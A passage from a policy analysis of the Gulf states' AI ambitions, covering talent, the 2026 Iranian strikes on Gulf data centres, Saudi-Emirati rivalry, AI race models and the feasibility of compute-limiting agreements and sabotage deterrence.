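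Surveys of the AI workforce make the Gulf look strong. Alexander cites an index from the International Finance Forum that ranks the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the top 20 countries for AI talent, with 1.1% of the world's AI workers between them. That is about twice their share of the world's population. Boston Consulting Group's study of talent counted 208,000 international moves. The UAE attracted 6% of them, or about 12,500 people, which was the third-highest share in the world and double what it attracted in 2024. Saudi Arabia attracted about 3% and had the best retention, with more than three arrivals for each departure.

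These surveys define AI workers very broadly, including people who install chatbots for a bank in Dubai but may not be able to design a training run. The training schemes are similarly broad. Saudi Arabia wants to train 100,000 experts in AI and related fields by 2030, as Zalayat reports, and has already passed its target of teaching a million Saudis some AI skills. Such schemes will help ministries and companies use AI, but they will produce frontier researchers only slowly, since becoming one takes years of work on large models.

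Few people build the Gulf's best models. Cheng and colleagues' paper on the first K2 Think has 31 authors. The citation in IFM's *K2 Think V2* lists 11 people for the successor model, ten of whom also worked on the first version. The group has therefore kept an experienced core, but it would lose considerable expertise if a few of them took jobs in California.

Zalayat calls the Gulf's shortage of skilled people acute. He argues that relying on imported experts leads countries to adopt technology without a solid scientific base, and that those experts may leave in a crisis. The K2 reports are good evidence against the first claim, at least for MBZUAI, which has published original research and explained its mistakes. The argument fits Saudi Arabia better, because Humain relies on Reflection AI to teach its staff and no Saudi model comes close to K2 Horizon.

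His warning about a crisis appeared seven weeks before the war with Iran began. All the recruitment and retention figures above also predate the war, so they can't show how many researchers left or turned down jobs afterwards. Migrants make up more than 90% of the UAE's population, and foreign researchers with offers elsewhere can leave more easily than citizens. The UAE does give skilled migrants long-term "golden visas" that don't depend on a job, which removes one reason to leave but not the danger of missile attacks.

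MBZUAI released K2 Horizon six months into this period, so the war evidently didn't break up its team. Its offices in Silicon Valley and Paris may have helped, because researchers who no longer wanted to live in Abu Dhabi could move without resigning. These offices protect the institute but not necessarily the UAE's independence. If most of the experienced staff end up in California, they will be subject to American law, and American employers could easily recruit them.

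AI may also reduce the number of researchers a country needs. Alexander notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI already did most of the coding at his company. If AI does more of the designing and testing of models, a small team with plenty of chips could achieve much more, which would suit Abu Dhabi. But the team would want the best available AI for that work, which for now comes from American companies. Losing access to it would slow the Gulf's own research when the Gulf most needed a replacement.

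## War, protection and Saudi-Emirati rivalry

The fourth test is whether the Gulf states can protect their AI capacity and whether they can act together. On its second day, the war with Iran tested their ability to protect that capacity.

### The attacks of 2026

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The same morning, debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

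Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* reports that in April another strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain, and shrapnel from an interception hit an Oracle building in Dubai. The same month, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' sources placed the real site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked by Iran, according to The Straits Times.

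In July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Bahrain confirmed only that it had intercepted Iranian attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*.

On September 15, AWS said that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE availability zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, so a fault in one doesn't stop the others. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has given no completion date.

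Services recovered much faster than the buildings because most customers had already restarted theirs in other countries, using backups or data they could still reach. Saudi Arabia's oil industry did better after the 2019 attack on the Abqaiq processing plant, which briefly halted nearly half of the country's production. It restored output within weeks by using spare capacity and quickly replacing parts, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Amazon's two Gulf regions had no comparable spare capacity nearby, and Iran kept attacking one of them.

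### Iran's reasons

The IRGC said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the American military. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said Iran had hit the Bahrain site to find out what such centres do for the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. Kahn notes that the American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But it isn't known whether the strikes affected any military computing, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew what was running in the buildings.

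RUSI suggests other motives that fit the choice of targets better. The strikes damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, used up scarce air defences and disrupted ordinary life. They also threatened companies that make up a large share of the American stock market. After the attacks another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia as well as Amazon. Chinese companies also run data centres in the Gulf, so a government that keeps some of its data with Alibaba may have gained a little protection from Iran as well as bargaining power with Washington.

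The July attack is the most worrying for a state that wants to make its own decisions, because American action in Iran made Bahrain's computing infrastructure a target. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, reports that the IRGC called the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of Iran's Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

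### Why data centres are hard to defend

A data centre is large, immobile and easy to see on satellite images. Its designers usually worry about spies and saboteurs on the ground, so they build fences and control who gets in. The chips are indoors, but much of the equipment that keeps them running, such as cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines, stands in the open, where a small drone can hit it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

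The costs also favour the attacker. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an American Patriot interceptor costs several million. Guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors reduce the difference, but a defender who relies on Patriots can run out of missiles long before the attacker runs out of drones.

Gulf air defences performed well. According to Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and about 95% of them failed to hit anything. Soliman concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible", but the other 5% amounted to 403 impacts in 68 days, about six a day.

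A high average interception rate is less reassuring for the owner of one very valuable site. The table shows the chance that at least one drone gets through, assuming each has the same independent chance of being stopped.

| Drones sent at one site | If defences stop 95% | If defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

In a real attack, a large swarm can overwhelm a radar, and guns beside the site may intercept more drones than the national average. One drone wouldn't destroy a 1-gigawatt campus, though it might shut down a building for months. But concentrating 5 gigawatts on one campus would give Iran a good reason to send 50 drones at once.

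Emirati officials seem to have drawn this conclusion. They are spreading the later phases around the country and considering underground halls, as well as sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. According to Reuters' sources, the redesign also includes interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The first phase is to continue with some added protection.

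Each of these measures has a drawback. Building a data centre underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). The UAE could probably afford that, because most of the cost of an AI data centre is chips and other computing equipment. But an underground hall still has to release its heat above ground, so some of the cooling equipment remains exposed. Spreading data centres out limits the damage from any one strike, but it gives the air force more sites to guard and makes it harder to train one large model on all the chips.

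Undamaged data centres still depend on equipment deliveries and submarine cables. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made deliveries slower and more expensive. It can also reduce chip production, because South Korea, which makes about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, gets some 70% of its crude oil from the Middle East. Kahn reports that 17 cables in the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia and Europe. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, can threaten that route. A data centre with damaged cables could still train models and serve local ministries, but it would struggle to sell services abroad.

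### How much of the defence is American

The UAE and Saudi Arabia operate their own air defences, but their most capable systems, Patriot and THAAD, are American. They depend on the United States for replacement interceptors, spare parts and much of their early warning of missile launches. Soliman's figures don't separate interceptions by Gulf crews from those by American forces, so they don't show how the Gulf states would have done alone.

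In a long war, the supply of interceptors matters more than the crews who fire them. Ten weeks of fighting brought more than 7,000 missiles and drones, and American bases needed the same kinds of interceptors as Gulf cities. Gulf governments could not have made up a shortfall by producing their own. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have also bought South Korean interceptors, but South Korea could not quickly replace the United States as a supplier.

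Washington has reduced its protection before. In 2021 it withdrew Patriot batteries from Saudi Arabia while the Houthis were still firing at the kingdom. American chips in Abu Dhabi would give Washington a stronger reason to stay, as Gulf rulers hope, but Iran cites American troops and companies among its reasons for attacking. Being near Al Dhafra air base will give Stargate UAE some protection, but Iran regularly targets the base.

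The UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore pass the military part of the fourth test only with American help. They can shoot down most of what Iran fires at them for some weeks, but then they need the US government to resupply them. The same government licenses their chips, so an American president could use military supplies as leverage in disputes over chips, or the reverse.

### Did the attacks deter investors?

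Soliman argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors and failed. In his view the Gulf still has capital, energy and a good location. State funds can wait decades for a return, and no other investors are putting $30–50 billion into a single gigawatt. A reply from the Gulf reaches users in South Asia in 25–40 milliseconds, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast. He also cites Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, who said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

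Atalan expects "delay and diversification rather than abandonment". He thinks construction may take longer, insurance may cost more and customers may want backups outside the region. Indian data-centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, partly because Gulf clients wanted to move work to India.

Two of Soliman's arguments are weaker than they look. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under the threat of a Chinese invasion, and with Ukraine, whose arms industry grew under Russian attack. But China has not bombed Taiwan's factories, and war does not create demand for rented computing as it does for weapons. His second argument, the Gulf's speed advantage, is real but often unimportant, because a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer. Saving a tenth of a second matters for a voice assistant but hardly at all for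 a long report.

The news since March supports him on governments and Atalan on foreign customers.

- **Construction:** State-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war, and Humain says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank expected Saudi Arabia and the UAE to award many new projects of all kinds in the second half of the year, despite higher shipping, insurance and construction costs (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, UAE to drive Gulf project pipeline despite rising conflict-related costs* (2026)).
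- **Insurance:** The early quote of 5% a year for war cover is the clearest sign of a higher price, and the July attacks gave insurers a reason not to lower it.
- **Financing:** The Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Humain was looking for an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors in September. The $667 million it had secured by November came through Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, so it is weak evidence that foreign lenders are comfortable.
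- **Tenants:** OpenAI suspended its plans to rent a huge data centre in the UAE after the damage to similar sites, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a Financial Times story. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had signed no lease more than a year after the announcement.

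The fourth item is the most important, because OpenAI was to be the main customer of Stargate UAE. The company told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, and the November agreements that Lee reported suggest it still wants the UAE as a customer and its funds as investors. Renting a building there is a much riskier commitment, and Iran would have hoped to see OpenAI hesitate over it.

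Experts at a June forum said that major companies "aren't going to walk away", an Abu Dhabi newspaper reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026). The experts may be right. By mid-March, only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres had been affected, Semafor reported, and computing is scarce enough that companies may accept some risk to get it. But companies that stay in the Gulf can still build their next gigawatt of capacity elsewhere.

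Losing foreign tenants would have mixed effects on Emirati independence. G42 would lose rent, but it might have more chips for Emirati use if Washington relaxed the rule that reserves most of the campus for American companies. According to Semafor, G42 has already built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. Its US capacity is out of range of Iranian drones but subject to American courts and officials.

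### How the two states differ

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have made different choices on almost every important question about AI infrastructure, even though they face the same enemy and rely on the same protector.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | Listed buyers need no licence; G42's approval lapses in April 2027 | Buyers need a licence |
| Main AI partners | OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle; Mistral in France | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, xAI |
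| Chinese suppliers | G42 has dropped Huawei; Alibaba operates in Dubai | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all operate there |
| American-led AI groupings | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Neither |
| Money | Abu Dhabi's funds are large for its population | Humain needs outside investors |
| Best home-made model | K2 Horizon | ALLaM |

Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for American companies looking for sites abroad, according to AGSI. In principle, they would get better terms from suppliers by buying together, but the UAE would have to share its better export status with a neighbour that still uses Huawei. American officials might then treat the UAE more like Saudi Arabia. The UAE therefore has a good reason to keep bargaining alone.

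Their political quarrel makes cooperation even harder. In December 2025 a Saudi-led coalition bombed a shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla, saying it contained Emirati weapons for separatists. The UAE denied this. By mid-July 2026 business executives were making contingency plans in case the feud escalated, according to PressTV's *Western firms draw up contingency plans as Saudi-UAE rift deepens* (2026). The claim warrants some caution because PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and was relaying someone else's report, but a cloud company with customers in both countries would have good reason to make such plans.

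Relations then improved. On July 21, senior Saudi and Emirati media officials posted similar messages about their countries' close ties, both at 7 p.m. Riyadh time (Azhari, *Saudi, UAE ministers use social media to signal unity*, 2026). In September, the two governments called for a united Gulf stance on the regional escalation (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia, UAE call for united Gulf stance amid regional escalation*, 2026). The UAE also publicly supported Saudi Arabia during waves of Houthi attacks in the autumn, though Emirati leaders still stress "strategic independence", according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi mends fences with Riyadh* (2026).

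A common enemy has evidently brought Saudi Arabia and the UAE closer on defence. None of these gestures involved chips, data or models, and the goodwill may not last once the missile attacks stop.

### A shared Gulf network

Two proposals would have the Gulf states pool their computing power. The more ambitious is the Middle East Institute's December 2025 plan for a single "AI stack" across all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. The members would coordinate investment, expand the regional power grid, align their regulations and share computing through one network. Each country would first build its own data centres quickly, then connect them to the others later. The institute hopes this will avoid both getting stuck waiting for everyone to agree and the waste of permanent fragmentation, which it sees in Europe.

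The order favours speed but leaves the hardest part, connecting the countries' data centres, until last. By then, each country would have its own suppliers, security rules and commitments to Washington. American export rules would also make connection harder. A chip that G42 bought without a licence can't simply be moved to Riyadh, and Saudi companies that rented large numbers of chips in Abu Dhabi would probably face American questions about their Chinese partners.

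Atalan proposes a more modest arrangement in which Gulf states would back one another up. If an attack stopped services in the UAE, data centres in Saudi Arabia or Qatar would take over the work. He suggests starting with joint drills, common rules for classifying data and agreed procedures for rerouting traffic.

A backup agreement is realistic because rivals can share infrastructure when the arrangement is narrow and useful to both. Qatar kept piping gas to the UAE while the UAE boycotted it from 2017 to 2021. Gulf countries also share an electricity link, used mainly in emergencies. But computing is more sensitive than gas because the host might be able to read the data it stores. Estonia has dealt with a similar problem by keeping copies of government data in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control. An Emirati data embassy in Saudi Arabia would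 need the same legal protection, and its encryption keys would have to stay in Abu Dhabi.

Location is the other weakness. Iran damaged data centres in two Gulf countries on the same morning, so a backup in a neighbouring country could fail in the same attack. Western Saudi Arabia is safer in that it is more than a thousand kilometres from Iran, but it is closer to the Houthis. Atalan therefore wants more backups in places such as India, Singapore and Turkey. Those would be safer from missiles, but they would make the Gulf's data and models depend on yet another government's consent.

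### One pole, two actors or the UAE alone

The Gulf states do not act together on AI. To count as a single pole, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would at least have to negotiate for chips jointly or agree who could use their combined capacity in an emergency, and they do neither. Washington can offer one country better terms than the other, as it did in July 2026, without drawing a joint response.

In late 2026, the Gulf is much better described as two smaller actors, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, than as a single pole. Each has its own national company, American partners and arrangement with the Commerce Department. The Gulf's planned capacity is also less impressive when divided by country. Soliman counts 8–10 gigawatts of planned AI computing across the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and the Abu Dhabi campus alone accounts for at least half of it.

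The UAE is the strongest candidate to become a pole by itself because it has the best export terms, the most money to spare for AI and the only Gulf model that comes close to the leading Chinese open-weight ones. But it is small and close to Iran, and its plans depend heavily on one emirate. Saudi Arabia is much larger, produces its own gas and can put data centres far from the Iranian coast, but it is behind in models and needs a licence for its chips. Abu Dhabi could make its system safer by keeping backups in Saudi Arabia, but it would then need Riyadh's cooperation in a crisis as well as Washington's.

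## What a third pole would do to the US-China race

If a Gulf state became a third pole, American and Chinese developers would have one more rival. Many people expect extra rivals to make a technology race less careful. In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, they do so on average, but there is an important exception, and the Gulf's present position fits it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They define the contest as follows:

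- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

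The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by accepting safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). If *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the runner-up has no reason to cut its precautions. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

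If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, the capability gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The table adds a third team.

| Third team's capability | Its gap to the leader | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third team | – | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 (far behind) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.65 (just behind the runner-up) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
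| 0.8 (between the other two) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

With full information, only the nearest rival affects the leader's safety. A third team makes no difference while it ranks third, even if it is close behind the runner-up, but it adds to the danger once it overtakes the runner-up.

This result depends on every team having the same enmity. If enmity varies, each rival sets its own limit on the leader's safety, equal to its gap behind the leader divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. A third team at 0.65 with an enmity of 1 would raise the chance of disaster to 75%, while a friendlier team at 0.8 with an enmity of 0.25 would leave it at 60%. A Gulf state with large stakes in American AI companies would probably be closer to the friendlier team, because it would mind an American victory less.

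The number of teams matters more before anyone knows how capable each will be. The next table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

In the last row, a third team adds danger because it makes a close finish more likely. The average gap between the top two teams falls from a third to a quarter.

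A third team can also make the race slightly safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. With a maximum capability of 3, the chance of disaster falls from 8.3% to 7.4%. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat two rivals than one.

### Where the model fits badly

Companies as well as states are racing to develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's example, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much compute goes into research, this would take 69 months. In the model, adding laboratories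 makes each one race harder.

The leading American laboratory's closest rival is probably another American company. If so, a Gulf state that overtook China would still not be the rival that determines how fast the leader moves. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan points out that it covers safety controls and audits and does not limit the speed of AI development.

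Armstrong and colleagues also treat each team's capability as unrelated to the others', but real developers share a great deal. Gulf laboratories use American chips, Chinese designs and training text generated by foreign models. An American leader worried about a Gulf rival could therefore withhold chips from it instead of cutting its own safety precautions. That option makes a Gulf contender less dangerous to the race, but it lasts only while the Gulf depends on American chips, and the Gulf would have to end that dependence to become an independent pole.

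The assumption of a single winner is disputed too. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the competition has no finish line because AI capabilities will spread quickly, so a temporary lead brings little reward. If that is right, developers have less reason to take risks to get ahead, and a third contestant matters less. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues instead that AI that does AI research by itself could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. AI already does a growing share of that research, which makes this scenario harder to dismiss, but nobody has yet seen a lead become permanent in this way.

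Finally, in the model only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality a trailing laboratory can also have an accident, and it may be more careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people's unsafe choices depended on how the competition was going rather than on the level of risk or their willingness to take risks. A Gulf laboratory in third place might therefore add some danger without changing anyone else's behaviour.

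### A Gulf tied to the United States

If the Gulf stays inside the American system, its data centres add only a little to American capacity. The expected Emirati and Saudi share of the world's AI compute is a little under 4%, compared with 72% for the United States. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its speed. On that assumption, giving American laboratories all of the Gulf's share would speed up their research by less than 3%.

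A longer lead over China could give American companies more time for safety. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely, because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But no American rule requires companies to use a lead to proceed more cautiously, and they could equally use it to get further ahead.

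The effect also depends on which companies get the compute. OpenAI and xAI, due to be the main American users of the largest Gulf projects, were behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. Giving them more capacity would narrow the gap at the top, which lowers safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The same data centres could therefore extend America's lead over China and tighten the race among American companies.

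Capabilities would spread mainly through paid access, which American developers can withdraw. Theft is the main exception. Running a model in Abu Dhabi requires storing a copy of its parameters there, and G42's monitoring system may not stop a spy from copying them.

An agreement with China would be easiest to extend to the Gulf in this case, because Washington could make compliance a condition of the next chip delivery. But Beijing would probably count the Gulf's data centres as American and ask for larger concessions.

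### A Gulf that both sides court

If the Gulf hedges between the US and China, it could shorten the American lead by renting compute to Chinese companies. American limits on such rentals keep this effect small for now. The effect would grow if Washington relaxed those limits to keep the Gulf as a customer, or if China began to export large numbers of its own chips.

Gulf hedging between the US and China may weaken the security conditions on AI sales more than it changes how fast either country develops AI. A supplier that fears losing a sale asks fewer questions about who will use the product. Washington has already tolerated Huawei's presence in Saudi Arabia, and China might make similar allowances. If each side keeps relaxing its terms to match the other, Gulf buyers will get the most powerful systems with minimal checks.

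Capabilities would also spread furthest here, because engineers in the same country, and sometimes the same company, would work with both American and Chinese technology. Some of this spread is harmless or useful, such as a hospital comparing two models. The danger is that advanced chips, model parameters and research methods could reach groups that neither government would have supplied.

A hedging state could help with a US-China agreement if both governments trusted it enough. It might host talks, or supply inspectors if the two countries would not accept each other's. China is also building institutions in which such a state could be active. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil and 12 Asian countries among the founders of a body that China proposed. But a hedging state benefits from the two powers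 competing for its business, and an agreement that ended the competition would reduce what each was willing to offer. A Gulf government might therefore sincerely support talks without wanting them to succeed quickly.

### A Gulf with its own frontier models

An autonomous Gulf would be a separate team, so the model applies to it most directly. The best Gulf AI model still trails the leading Chinese and American ones. While a Gulf developer trails both, it adds no pressure on the American leader in the full-information case. If it passed China, it would add pressure, and the amount would depend on how hostile the Gulf and the United States had become.

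A Gulf state that became an independent AI power might be quite hostile to the United States. The American system is so convenient that a Gulf state would probably leave it for full autonomy only after a quarrel with Washington. The friendly relations of 2026, when Gulf funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, are therefore a poor guide to how a Gulf that had broken away would treat the United States.

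If an independent Abu Dhabi kept publishing its models, AI capabilities could spread further than they would from a US-aligned Gulf. In a paper on competing laboratories, Gan finds that openness can slow a race. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. But this requires every laboratory to take part. If only the Emirati laboratory published, its rivals would gain its methods while keeping their own secret, and anyone with enough chips could run a frontier model that no government could recall.

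A third pole would make agreements harder to arrange. The number of monitoring tasks would rise from two to six, because each party would have to watch two others instead of one. Any party might also refuse to sign because it distrusts just one of the others.

When a Gulf developer reaches the frontier could matter as much as the number of competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause if their systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race if they are far beyond that point. If governments behave similarly, a Gulf developer that arrived early could still join a pause, but by the time a later one arrived, the others might be unwilling to stop.

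### Why host states would have to join an agreement

The United States and China have started talks on AI without the Gulf. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments can do all of this by themselves, but they would need other countries' help to limit compute.

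The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a detailed example of such a limit. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

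Such a pause works only if each side has time to respond when someone secretly carries on. Gan gives a formula for how long a developer that relies on its own research would need to reach the paused frontier:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

Here *e* is the constant 2.718, not enmity. L is how many months behind the developer starts, and κ is its research capacity relative to the leader's. Gan takes κ to be the square root of the developer's relative compute. Research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every 12 months, because everyone keeps installing chips during the pause. The table uses today's American and Chinese shares of compute, 72% and 10%, and a Gulf share of 4%.

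| Who keeps developing in secret | Months behind at the start | Compute relative to the US | Months to reach the paused frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| China alone | 6 | 14% | 10 |
| China, using all Gulf compute as well | 6 | 19% | 9 |
| A Gulf developer with all Gulf compute | 12 | 6% | 20 |
| A Gulf developer with a fifth of it | 12 | 1% | 30 |

In the second row, the extreme case for a hedging Gulf, the Gulf's help saves China only a little over a month. That month could still matter because, in Gan's main example, the pause is worth keeping only while the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond. As compute grows, the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months after about eight months if China acts alone, and after about five if it can use the Gulf's chips. Better monitoring would extend both periods.

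The last two rows matter more for a five-year pause. Even a Gulf developer with a fifth of the region's compute would reach the frontier in 30 months, half the length of the pause. If chip deliveries stopped on the first day, a large programme would take about 37 months instead of 20, and the small one about 82 instead of 30, so the United States could hold back the small programme for the full five years but not the large one. These times may be too short because they assume a developer as efficient as the leader, which no Gulf laboratory is yet. They may also be too long because they leave out anything the developer might learn from others. But a Gulf outside the agreement would clearly be a problem long before the five years ended.

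The physical checks also require the host's consent. At Stargate UAE, Washington could order OpenAI to stop a training run, but it couldn't let a Chinese inspector into an Emirati building. It could offer Beijing the records from G42's monitoring system or Nvidia's location tool, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them. Some chips may also be on Emirati military sites, where the government would be especially reluctant to allow inspectors.

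The threat of Iranian attack makes inspection harder still. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware, plan for its consolidation and tell each other where their main data centres are. The UAE's plan to spread out its data centres, perhaps with some underground, is a sensible defence against Iranian drones, but it would give inspectors more sites to find and would look suspicious to anyone who feared a hidden training run.

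An agreement to limit compute would need the signatures of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so they could ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or a promise of military protection. The limit might therefore give Gulf governments more influence over US and Chinese decisions than their own models do.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists expect governments to restrain each other with threats before they sign any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. This threat should lead each state to hold back and accept inspection. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on other assets.

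*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian research institute that favours a halt to advanced AI, tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The most serious failure is that a state has to know when its rival has crossed the red line, but AI improves gradually and much of the evidence is inside private companies. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line. MIRI replies that this leaves very little time to react, and that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. The computer worm Stuxnet, the best-known precedent for such sabotage, likely damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

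Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state which stops its programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has some promise but could lead to military escalation, especially if projects became so well protected that only missiles could stop them.

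Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race, and that states would consider sabotage with or without their proposal. They think clear warnings, graduated responses and inspections would make sabotage less chaotic. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response. That is a fair point about deterrence in general, but it is less convincing for AI because a training run, unlike a blackout, can look like ordinary business.

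Nearly all of this debate is about two powers, and MIRI explicitly excludes third parties. Adding the Gulf changes the argument in several ways.

American data centres in Abu Dhabi would be easier targets for China than the same data centres in Texas. A Chinese strike on American soil would risk nuclear war. An attack on a data centre in a third country, perhaps through a proxy, would carry less risk, so China might see it as a convenient intermediate step. Iran has already attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf without hitting the United States itself.

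Those attacks also provide some rare evidence about physical sabotage. Most of Amazon's customers recovered quickly by moving elsewhere, which supports MIRI's view that sabotage mostly causes delay. The evidence is only partial, because Iran hit ordinary cloud services, and a developer that lost its largest training cluster might have no comparable cluster to move to.

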